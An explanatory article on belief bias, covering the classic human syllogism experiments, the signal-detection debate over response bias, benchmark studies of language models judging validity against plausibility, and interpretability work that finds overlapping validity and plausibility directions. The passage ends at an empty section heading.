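# Training and testing AI systems to judge arguments independently of their conclusions

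## What belief bias is and how it is measured

Belief bias is the tendency to let the plausibility of a conclusion influence one's judgement of whether it follows from the reasons given. People who show the bias accept bad arguments because they already agree with the conclusion, and find fault with good ones because they don't. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1920s. It now matters for artificial intelligence because language models show the same tendency and developers ask them to judge large numbers of arguments.

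A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions. To use one as a judge, a developer gives it an argument, a worked solution or the record of a debate, asks whether the reasoning holds or which side won, and treats the answer as the verdict. Developers can use these verdicts to train or supervise other AI systems, so a judge that confuses a believable conclusion with a valid argument can pass that error on to them.

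### Validity and truth

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, so even an argument made entirely of false statements can be valid. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, which means its conclusion is always true as well. Plausibility is how likely a single statement seems, given what one already knows. It comes in degrees, but experimenters usually treat it as yes-or-no. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) counts a conclusion as plausible if it is true in the actual world and implausible if it is false.

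Most research on belief bias uses syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, each relating two of three terms by "all", "some", "no" or "some are not". The four below come from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), with "inexpensive" changed to "cheap".

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
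| **Valid** | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| **Invalid** | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

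The argument with the implausible conclusion is valid. If some cigarettes are cheap and nothing addictive is cheap, then those cheap cigarettes are not addictive, so some cigarettes are not addictive. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, presumably the claim that nothing addictive is cheap, since plenty of addictive things are.

The invalid argument with the plausible conclusion has exactly the same premises. It only turns the conclusion around, into something everybody accepts: heroin is addictive and is not a cigarette. But the premises do not establish this. Imagine a world in which the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes, and in which shops also sell cheap cigarettes that are harmless. Both premises hold there and the conclusion is false. One such world is enough to make the argument invalid, however true its conclusion happens to be in ours. (The valid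 argument with the plausible conclusion is a warning of another kind. Its conclusion is true and its logic is fine, yet it is unsound if anyone anywhere sells cheap cigarettes.)

An item is congruent if it is valid with a plausible conclusion or invalid with an implausible one, and incongruent if validity and plausibility conflict. A careful logician and someone who judges only by the conclusion will give the same answer on every congruent item, so only incongruent items can distinguish them. Syllogisms are suitable test items because logic determines the right answer, which it does not do for material such as the political arguments that people have rated in other studies.

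### The 1983 experiments

Claims of belief bias were already half a century old when Evans and his co-authors, at Plymouth Polytechnic in England, set out to test them. Many of the early studies had badly worded problems or no statistical tests. Revlin and colleagues had also argued that much of the apparent bias arose because people often read "all A are B" as if it also meant "all B are A". Evans and colleagues therefore used only premises of the forms "no A are B" and "some C are B", which mean the same when their terms are swapped. If Revlin's explanation was right, the bias should then have disappeared.

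The experimenters also needed conclusions that could switch from plausible to implausible without changing logical form, so they swapped the order of the terms. For example, "some rich people are not millionaires" is obviously true, while "some millionaires are not rich people" is obviously odd. A separate group of 32 people rated such statements on a seven-point scale and confirmed the contrast. The experimenters then embedded the premises in passages of about 80 words, written like newspaper items on police dogs, smoking or foreign aid. They told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Each student solved four problems, one from each cell, in the first two experiments and eight in the third.

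| Share of students who accepted the conclusion | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |
| All 120, weighted by group size | 89% | 56% | 71% | 10% |

The bottom row gives the figures that later writers usually quote. The 1983 paper reports only the results of the separate experiments, but their weighted average matches these figures.

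The students accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones, so logic had some effect on their answers. But in the first experiment, when the conclusion was plausible, 92% said "yes" whether or not it followed. The second experiment tested whether the passages were distracting students, by giving one group only the premises, and whether having to explain their answers affected them, by letting another group answer without explaining. Neither change made a significant difference. In the third, the instructions told students to say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion logically followed. Two thirds still accepted the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the task.

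Some of the students thought aloud, and the experimenters sorted the recordings by the order in which students mentioned the premises and conclusion. Students who talked only about the conclusion answered according to its plausibility on 70% of the valid-implausible problems and 73% of the invalid-plausible ones. When students worked forward from the premises, as they did about a quarter of the time, these figures fell to 30% and 54%. Working forward therefore helped more on the valid-implausible problems than on the invalid-plausible ones.

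The design has a weakness that rewording cannot fix. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so students who rejected these arguments may have been reacting to the premises rather than the conclusion. Evans and colleagues replied that most of the students who did start from the premises accepted the conclusion, which is reassuring but rests on a minority of the answers. They also noted that the plausible conclusions scored close to the top of the rating scale, while the implausible ones averaged only about a point below its middle. The pull towards "yes" was therefore probably stronger than the pull towards "no".

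### The content effect

To compare one judge with another it helps to have a single number. Bertolazzi and colleagues define the content effect (CE) as the average of two differences in accuracy:

CE = ½ [(accuracy on valid-plausible − accuracy on valid-implausible) + (accuracy on invalid-implausible − accuracy on invalid-plausible)]

Accuracy is the acceptance rate for valid arguments and the rejection rate for invalid ones. In the pooled 1983 data, students were right on 89% of the valid-plausible items and 56% of the valid-implausible ones, a difference of 33 points. They were right on 90% of the invalid-implausible items and 29% of the invalid-plausible ones, a difference of 61 points. The content effect is the average of these two differences, 47 points, or 0.47. Calculated separately for the three experiments, it is 65, 38.5 and 49.5 points. That is a wide spread for one laboratory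 using nearly the same materials, and a reason not to treat 47 points as a fixed property of human reasoning.

The measure runs from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that plausibility determines every answer. A score of zero is ambiguous, because a perfect logician, a judge who calls every argument valid and a judge who tosses a coin all score zero. A low content effect is therefore a good result only when accuracy is also high. One shared task for language models used a different formula, so its scores are not on this scale.

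A little algebra exposes a deeper limit. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, worked it out for the gap in accuracy between congruent and incongruent items, which is the content effect under another name. Write H for the share of valid arguments that a judge accepts and F for the share of invalid arguments that the judge accepts. Accuracy on invalid arguments is then 1 − F, and the formula rearranges to

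CE = ½ (H + F, plausible conclusions) − ½ (H + F, implausible conclusions)

Each half is the rate at which the judge says "valid". The students called 80% of the arguments with plausible conclusions valid and 33% of those with implausible ones, and 80 − 33 is again 47. The content effect thus measures how much more often a judge says "valid" when the conclusion is plausible. It does not measure whether the judge also becomes worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

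### Worse reasoning, or a lower bar?

For decades psychologists thought that people were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion was plausible, and the students' answers appear to support this. When conclusions were implausible, the students accepted 56% of valid arguments and 10% of invalid ones, a gap of 46 points. When conclusions were plausible, they accepted 89% and 71%, a gap of 18 points.

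Dual-process theories offer an explanation of belief bias. *In two minds*, a review by Evans (2003), describes a fast, automatic system that responds from knowledge and habit (System 1) and a slow, effortful one that can handle abstract logic (System 2), which compete to control the answer. Theorists disagree about the order in which the two processes occur. *Unifying Models for Belief and Syllogistic Reasoning* (Brand, Riesterer and Ragni, 2021) describes the selective scrutiny account, in which people accept plausible conclusions without checking them and check only the implausible ones. In another account, misinterpreted necessity, people reason first and rely on plausibility when a conclusion is possible but not certain. In a third family of models, both processes run at the same time.

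*Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning* (Stupple and Ball, 2008) used viewing times to test whether people notice when logic and belief support different answers. The 48 students in the study had to click to uncover each premise and the conclusion, and a computer recorded how long they looked. They spent longer on the premises when an argument's validity conflicted with the believability of its conclusion, as one would expect if they felt the conflict and had to resolve it. Among invalid arguments alone, though, the difference was not statistically reliable. Other evidence for two processes in reasoning comes from experiments that require quick answers, which make people rely more on plausibility and less on logic.

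In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit challenged the observation that all these theories were built to explain. They argued that plausibility mainly changes how ready people are to say "valid", called response bias, and has little effect on their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, called sensitivity. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) explains the distinction with signal detection theory, a standard model in research on perception and memory. In this model, every argument gives the judge some impression of strength, and the judge says "valid" when that impression exceeds a threshold. Valid arguments feel stronger on average, but some invalid arguments feel stronger than some valid ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of valid and invalid arguments, measured in standard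 deviations. Response bias is the height of the threshold.

Two judges can have the same sensitivity, a d′ of exactly 1, but different thresholds for accepting an argument. The strict judge accepts 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, while the lenient judge accepts 84% and 50%. Subtracting the rates makes the lenient judge look better at logic, with a gap of 34 points against 24, although both distinguish valid from invalid arguments equally well. Subtraction misleads because the threshold crosses the thick part of one bell curve and the thin tail of the other, so moving it changes the two acceptance rates by different amounts.

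If a single judge uses the high bar for implausible conclusions and the low bar for plausible ones, the judge says "valid" to 19% of the first group and 67% of the second, a content effect of 48 points. That is almost exactly the human figure, even though the judge is equally able to tell valid arguments from invalid ones in both groups.

Dube and his co-authors had people rate their confidence as well as answer, which let them trace how H and F rise together as people become more willing to call an argument valid. Subtracting F from H assumes that this relationship is a straight line. They found a curve, and the results for plausible and implausible conclusions lay along the same one. In another of their experiments, which Rotello and Heit recount, people judged abstract syllogisms with no meaningful content. Half the conclusions were valid, but one group was told that 85% were and the other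 that only 15% were. If the first group's answers are treated as the "plausible" condition and the second group's as the "implausible" one, accuracy is 74% on "congruent" items and 44% on "incongruent" ones, an apparent content effect of 30 points that beliefs about the conclusions could not have caused.

The challenge does not fully rule out the older view. In the experiment by Dube and his co-authors that used plausible and implausible conclusions, d′ is nearly equal for the two, at about 0.8 and 0.9. The same calculation on the pooled 1983 figures gives about 0.7 and 1.4, so those students do seem to have reasoned worse about conclusions they agreed with. Pooled figures can mislead, however. Averaging the strict judge and the lenient judge described above gives acceptance rates of 57% for valid arguments and 28% for invalid ones, and a d′ of 0.76, even though each judge has a d′ of 1.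 If people vary more in how strictly they judge plausible conclusions than implausible ones, averaging alone could produce a difference in sensitivity, or hide a real one.

Klauer and Kellen objected to the 2010 paper in 2011, arguing that the line is straight for plain "valid" or "invalid" answers, which most of the field collects. Dube and colleagues defended their analysis. In 2013, Trippas and two other psychologists reported that plausibility always changed how readily people answered "valid", but that it also affected sensitivity among people of higher cognitive ability, on complex syllogisms and when there was no time limit. In the largest test, a 2018 meta-analysis, Trippas and colleagues, including Dube, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants using a model that allows for differences between people and between syllogisms. Plausibility did not generally change sensitivity across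 the studies, but its effect on sensitivity was still linked to reasoning ability, so the average may hide some people whose reasoning does suffer.

A forced-choice task can avoid the need to adjust statistically for people's threshold for calling an argument valid. In the first two experiments of *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), people saw two syllogisms together and had to pick the valid one, so a general readiness to say "valid" could not affect their choice. Belief bias did not appear in either experiment.

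Even if sensitivity stays the same, it may be premature to call what changes "response bias". Trippas and colleagues point out that two explanations predict identical answers in the four-cell design. People may set a lower bar for plausible conclusions, which is a change in how they decide, or every argument for a plausible conclusion may seem stronger to them by the same amount, which is a change in how they perceive arguments. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, built a two-step version of the model to separate these explanations, and their experiments favoured the lower bar. The evidence from people now leans that way, though the exception for able reasoners remains.

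A single content-effect score for a language model has the same ambiguity, which matters for whether the model's errors can be corrected. A model that accepts arguments more readily when their conclusions are plausible can still rate valid arguments above invalid ones when the conclusions are equally plausible. Using a different threshold for each kind of conclusion would correct many of its verdicts. Changing the threshold would not help a model that behaved like the 24 students in the first 1983 experiment, who accepted plausible conclusions at the same rate whether or not they followed from the premises. Distinguishing between these two models requires all four acceptance rates, for valid and invalid arguments with plausible and implausible conclusions.

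## Syllogism experiments on language models

Language models learn from text written by people who show belief bias, and they also learn from it which statements are usually true. Both probably affect how the models judge arguments. Researchers have tested for this since 2022, mostly by giving models the four kinds of syllogism from the 1983 experiments and counting how often they answer "valid".

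### The first tests, 2022 to 2024

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) was an early comparison of models with people. The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, wrote new problems so that none could have appeared in the models' training data. The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024 covers Chinchilla, three PaLM 2 models and GPT-3.5 on three tasks.

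In the easiest task, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." by choosing between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". Both nearly always chose correctly, and content did not reliably affect their accuracy. But on syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when plausibility and validity agreed. Their main error, like that of the 1983 students, was accepting a plausible conclusion whether or not it followed. The syllogisms that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even within a single cell of the design.

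The third task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, but far more people pick the 3 than the 7. The task gets easier when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Realistic rules like this one helped people and three of the models, and there was weaker evidence that they helped the other two. This effect is loosely related to belief bias, because an arbitrary rule about letters and numbers is unfamiliar rather than implausible.

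*Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (Ando, Morishita and colleagues, 2023) adapted problems that psychologists in Japan had used with people. The test has 375 items in English and Japanese, and the model has to decide whether the premises entail the conclusion, contradict it or do neither. In one item, the premises "some animals are human beings" and "all animals are tomatoes" entail the conclusion "some humans are tomatoes". In English, GPT-3.5 was right on 57% of the items that fit common sense and 31% of those that do not. It scored 61% when letters replaced the words, so the gap came from absurd content lowering its accuracy, not from sensible content raising it.

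That 26-point drop is hard to interpret. An item counts as inconsistent with common sense if any of its statements is, so the model's errors may have come from a premise, such as one about tomatoes, rather than the conclusion. The scores also combine items whose conclusions followed, where GPT-3.5 got 80% right, with items whose conclusions did not, where it got only 38% right. Part of the drop could come from different proportions of these items in the two groups being compared. Finally, the model scored 26% on items designed to detect reading "all A are B" as if it also meant "all B are A", a misreading that the premises of the 1983 experiments ruled out.

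Developers usually train a raw language model further on example instructions with good answers (instruction tuning), and often on human ratings of its answers. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked whether this extra training strengthens the bias. They gave raw models and their tuned versions 672 syllogisms about real things and 672 with invented words such as "zint" and "thade". Two scores, each from −1 to 1, measure how far real content moved a model's answers towards plausibility.

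| Model | Bias score, valid arguments | Bias score, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci (raw) | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 (tuned) | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 (tuned, with human feedback) | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (raw) | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 (tuned) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B (raw) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (tuned) | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Tuning seems to create almost all of the bias, but a model that answers at random also scores zero, and in the GPT-3 family accuracy rose together with bias. Perhaps the raw models could hardly do the task, and tuning made them good enough at it to show a bias they already had. Itzhak and colleagues gave the raw models a few examples of the format, and the bias scores mostly stayed low, which is some evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The bias score can also mislead. The larger of two Flan-T5 models accepted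 more invalid arguments with plausible conclusions than the smaller one, but got a lower bias score for invalid arguments because it also accepted more invalid nonsense arguments.

GPT-4 was an exception to the pattern of accuracy and bias rising together. It judged 84% of the syllogisms correctly, more than any of the older GPT models. When GPT-4 and DaVinci-003 were each given one example first, GPT-4's bias scores (0.15 and 0.41) were slightly lower than DaVinci-003's (0.20 and 0.47).

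Some mistakes on syllogisms come from something other than belief bias, such as sensitivity to the order of the terms, which has nothing to do with how plausible a conclusion is. In *A systematic comparison of syllogistic reasoning in humans and language models* (2024), Eisape and colleagues compared people with the PaLM 2 models. The models did better than the average person but reached only about 75% accuracy, according to a summary by Dong, Liò and colleagues in *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026). *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on judging validity regardless of content, points out that even the largest models were sensitive to the order of the terms.

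### Five thousand valid arguments

In *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025) at Japan's National Institute of Informatics built a much larger test of 5,000 Japanese syllogisms, all valid and all with implausible conclusions. The model has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the conclusion follows. The researchers also tested the models on more than 300 NeuBAROCO items that conflict with common sense. Some of the models have a setting that controls how much they reason before answering.

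| Model | BIS Reasoning 1.0 | NeuBAROCO, inconsistent items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimum effort | 69.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 99.6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| llm-jp-3.1-13b-instruct4 | 84.7% | 73.7% |
| llm-jp-3-13b-instruct3 | 11.1% | 22.5% |
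| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2% | 61.1% |

Since every argument in the new test is valid, "yes" is always the right answer, and a one-line program that prints "yes" would beat GPT-5-mini. The scores near 100% therefore cannot distinguish a model that follows the logic from one that is simply inclined to agree. NeuBAROCO also contains arguments that do not follow, and GPT-5-mini scores eight points lower there. (Some of those errors may be disagreements about convention. NeuBAROCO's answer key takes "all A are B" to imply that some A exist, as Aristotle did, and modern logic does not.)

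The low scores are more informative, though they have the same problem in reverse. Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, accepted only 7% of 5,000 valid arguments, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The obvious explanation is that it rejected arguments because their conclusions were implausible, but a general reluctance to say "yes" would produce the same result, and the test has no plausible conclusions for comparison. Some of the older llm-jp models, from a Japanese research project, also failed because they deliberated until they hit the length limit without giving an answer.

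*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which tests inferences about what is probable, found that most models were biased towards either "yes" or "no", which their overall accuracy concealed. The bias shrank with model size in the Qwen 3 family but grew with it in the DeepSeek-R1 models.

Nguyen and colleagues also took 100 arguments that GPT-4o had wrongly rejected and asked about them again. Repeating the original question corrected only 5 answers, so the errors were not due to chance. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 87, and warning it that the content might conflict with its beliefs corrected 76. A politely worded version of the original question corrected 65, while a casual one corrected 3. Since politeness does not change a syllogism's logic, at least part of the improvement must have come from a change in how GPT-4o approached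 the question, perhaps including a greater readiness to say "yes". Because all 100 arguments were valid, the test cannot distinguish such a change from better reasoning.

### Fourteen models and two answer keys

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models on valid and invalid arguments. The researchers started with 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each, one with invented words, one with the premises in the opposite order and one with both changes. The models ranged from a Llama model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to models with several hundred billion. Each model judged all 160 items with four kinds of prompt, at three levels of randomness.

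Each item has one ground-truth label for whether the argument is valid and another for whether its conclusion is believable. Poddar and colleagues asked the models only whether the conclusion follows, then scored each answer against both labels. On average, the answers matched validity 81.7% of the time and believability 56.2%. They conclude that the models are good at formal logic but struggle to judge plausibility. The results don't support the claim about plausibility, because the models were never asked to judge it. The two labels agree on 82 of the 160 items, so a model that judged validity perfectly would match the believability label 51% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was right about validity on 99.6% of the items, matched it 51.7% of the time.

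The gap in accuracy between congruent and incongruent items is the better measure. It averaged 10.8 points. Two of the 14 models had negative gaps, and the other 12 had positive gaps ranging from about 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B to less than one for GPT-OSS-20B. The most surprising result was a 28-point gap for the "thinking" version of Qwen3-Next 80B, which its developers trained to reason before answering.

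However, an imbalance in the items distorts these figures. Conclusions made of invented words are neither plausible nor implausible, but the researchers counted them as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 congruent items are invalid and 58 of the 78 incongruent items are valid. A model that rejected every argument would be right on 78% of the congruent items and 26% of the incongruent ones, a gap of 52 points without any belief bias.

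The last column of the table uses the published figures to estimate how much of each gap comes from this imbalance. It shows the gap a model would have if it accepted valid and invalid arguments at its observed overall rate for each, regardless of their conclusions.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Accuracy, congruent | Accuracy, incongruent | Observed gap | Gap if plausibility had no effect |
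|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 | about 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 | about 23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 86.3% | 58.3% | 28.0 | about 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87% | 95.0% | 82.5% | 12.5 | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92% | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 | about 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 0.9 | under 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 | under 1 |
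| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | about −25 |

The thinking model's gap can be explained without belief bias. The model rejected more than half of the valid arguments and almost all of the invalid ones, which is enough to produce a gap of about 30 points on this set of items. Most of Llama 3.2 3B's gap has the same cause. Gemma 3 27B accepted 93% of the valid arguments and more than half of the invalid ones, which should have given it a gap of about −25 points. Its observed gap was −13.7, which suggests that plausibility pulled its answers in the usual direction, even though a negative gap looks like the opposite of belief bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a fairly accurate model, shows the clearest remaining effect in the table, with a gap ten points wider than its acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments predict.

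Across all 14 models, the same calculation accounts for about 7 of the 10.8 points. The remaining points, about 4, may be an underestimate of the bias on meaningful arguments, because 80 of the 122 items counted as unbelievable are nonsense.

Poddar and colleagues also found that more accurate models had smaller gaps. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that is right on 99.5% of these items cannot have a gap of more than about one point. Accuracy seems to depend more on how developers train a model than on its size. GPT-OSS-20B was right on 99.5% of the items, while Llama 3.3 70B, which has more than three times as many parameters, was right on 70%. In the Japanese results, the two llm-jp models in the earlier table both have 13 billion parameters, but the newer one accepted 85% of the valid arguments and the older one accepted 11%.

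### Reasoning before answering

Changing the prompt made little difference in the 14-model study. Adding four worked examples, including one with a plausible conclusion that did not follow, lowered average accuracy from 82.7% to 79.1%. Telling the models to think step by step had no measurable effect, but the same prompt told them to respond with exactly one word, so it barely tested written-out reasoning.

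The results for GPT-5-nano are better evidence that reasoning helps. Raising its reasoning effort from minimum to medium lifted its score from 69% to 99% on the valid-only test and by 18 points on the NeuBAROCO items, which are harder to pass by always answering "yes". Qwen3-32B gained less from its thinking mode. Its score rose four points on NeuBAROCO and did not improve on the valid-only test, where it already scored 99.6% without thinking.

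*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chains of thought often showed the same belief bias as direct answers. The prompt asked the models to analyse each argument step by step and ignore how realistic the statements were, but they still wrote logical-looking steps that ended with the verdict that matched the conclusion's plausibility. A chain of thought can rationalise an answer as well as produce one. The experiment also cut the chains off at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

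Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, systematically varied the amount of reasoning and used arguments longer than syllogisms. They gave 22 open-weight models (models anyone can download) ten statements that together ranked eleven things, such as countries by population. Each model then had to judge whether one item ranked above another, sometimes several links away. The statements followed the real order, reversed it or shuffled it, and the researchers told the models to use only the comparisons given.

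When the models had to answer at once, they did better with the real order than with the reversed one in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject. The better a model knew the real order, the worse it tended to do when the statements reversed it, as one would expect if its knowledge was interfering. When the models could reason first, using up to 1,024 tokens, accuracy on the reversed orders rose in 98 of the 110 combinations. Pairs further apart in the chain needed more reasoning. A similar test on 99 people used animals ranked by weight. Those who saw shuffled orders were also less accurate, particularly when the statements contradicted the animals' real weights.

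This is good evidence that reasoning reduces the influence of prior knowledge, at least in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but it covers only part of belief bias. The statements always either proved or disproved the conclusion, so no model had to notice that a plausible conclusion was consistent with the statements but did not follow from them, which was hardest for the 1983 students.

### What remains in stronger models

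Stronger models have largely overcome the bias on ordinary syllogisms. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5 all 256 possible forms of syllogism, once with real words and three more times with other kinds of terms. The model had to decide whether the statements could all be true at once and, if so, draw a circle diagram. It made one error with real words and none with long strings of random symbols. Giving the same answer every time would have scored 91%, because only 24 of the 256 forms are valid, but GPT-5 did far better. Depending on the wording, 6% to 10% of its verdicts were correct but came with a wrong diagram or explanation. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, and its successors have almost no room to improve on this test.

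A perfect score on syllogisms is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are only 24 valid forms and logic textbooks list them all. A model that has learned the list could pass without any general ability to set plausibility aside. A test on which every strong model gets full marks also cannot reveal a bias that appears only when the reasoning is difficult. Early results from Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such a bias may exist. Content made no measurable difference on their easiest task, but the same models showed a clear bias on the harder ones.

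Models trained to reason seem to have shifted towards formal logic beyond syllogisms too. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested ten patterns of inference, including some that formal logic accepts and ordinary people reject. For instance, from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" it formally follows that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside, because classical logic counts any "if" statement with a false first half as true. The four reasoning models accepted such arguments almost every time. Even when the prompt told them to judge by relevance and common sense, two of them (the GPT-OSS models) gave answers that matched formal logic about as often as everyday judgement. If anything, these models give too little weight to considerations that an ordinary reader would count, which is a different problem from belief bias.

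Language models may still hold on to beliefs in tasks with no fixed list of argument forms to learn. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning with rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly", where new information can overturn a reasonable conclusion. It found statistically significant confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. A Gemma 4 model appeared to be an exception, but that result depended on the order of the questions.

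## How models represent validity and plausibility internally

Counting a model's errors shows how much plausibility sways its verdicts, but not how it does so. When a model's weights are public, researchers can read the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Since 2024, several groups have used these numbers to look for the source of belief bias, and some have altered them to try to remove the bias.

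### Concepts as directions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. The point moves from layer to layer, and the model predicts the next token from the last token's position after the final layer.

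Many researchers think that models store general concepts as directions in this space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists the "truth direction" of Marks and Tegmark among the evidence for it. They found that a simple linear classifier could tell true statements from false ones across many topics.

Finding such a direction takes only averages. To get a validity direction, a researcher collects the activations at one layer for arguments that the model calls valid and for arguments that it calls invalid, averages each group and subtracts:

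validity direction = mean activation for "valid" − mean activation for "invalid"

Suppose a network had only two numbers per token. If the "valid" arguments average (5, 2) and the "invalid" ones (2, 1), the validity direction is the difference, (3, 1). If single statements that the model labels true average (4, 6) and those it labels false average (3, 3), the plausibility direction is (1, 3). Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lengths, which here is (3 + 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6.

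A cosine of 0.6 means that moving a point one unit along the plausibility direction also moves it 0.6 units along the validity direction. A model that used these two directions to judge arguments would lean towards "valid" whenever the conclusion was plausible, whatever the premises. This overlap is large, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to zero.

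### Two overlapping directions

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for this overlap in ten Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms by filling all 64 possible pairs of premises with ten sets of related words, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half the conclusions are plausible, and about 42% of the syllogisms are valid. The models answered either in one word or after writing out their reasoning.

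Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B had a content effect of 0.348. It accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of those with implausible ones. Among invalid arguments, it accepted 32% of those with plausible conclusions and 2% of those with implausible ones. These rates give an estimated sensitivity (d′) of about 2.3 for implausible conclusions and roughly 2.9 for plausible ones, though the perfect score makes the second figure imprecise. The model therefore mostly applied a lower threshold for accepting arguments with plausible conclusions, and was no worse at telling which of them were valid.

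To find the plausibility direction, the researchers had the models judge 1,056 conclusions, each in isolation, as true or false. They took both directions from the activations at the last token before the answer. They tested each direction by steering, which means adding it to the activations when the model was about to answer "invalid" or "false" and subtracting it when the model was about to answer "valid" or "true". Steering had almost no effect in the early layers but reversed nearly every verdict in some late layers.

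In the late layers where steering worked, the validity and plausibility directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 in the two models the paper describes in most detail. As controls, the researchers computed directions for telling harmful requests from harmless ones and for telling broader categories from narrower ones. These had similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction. Steering with plausibility vectors also flipped validity verdicts, and steering with validity vectors flipped judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, this kind of steering flipped more than three quarters of the answers at the best layer. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it flipped about half.

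In a regression on 57 combinations of model and prompt, each 0.1 increase in the overlap, measured by cosine similarity, was associated with a content effect about 0.056 higher (p = 0.017), though the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.10. Answering without reasoning was associated with an increase of 0.188, so reasoning mattered far more than the differences in overlap between models.

The method may partly create the link. The researchers sorted arguments by the model's own verdicts, so a biased model's "valid" group contains too many plausible conclusions. In Qwen2.5-32B's answers to the test items, about 67% of the arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. The validity direction is the difference between the two groups' averages, so it includes some plausibility, and it includes more when the model is more biased.

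The two directions may also overlap for a simpler reason, which is that both reflect a general tendency to approve. "Valid" and "true" are both words of approval, and the measurement comes just before the model produces one of them. The control tasks would not reveal this tendency, because "harmless" and "hypernym" (the term for a broader category) don't express approval. A better control would ask the model to approve or reject something unrelated, such as the grammar of a sentence.

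### What chain of thought leaves unexplained

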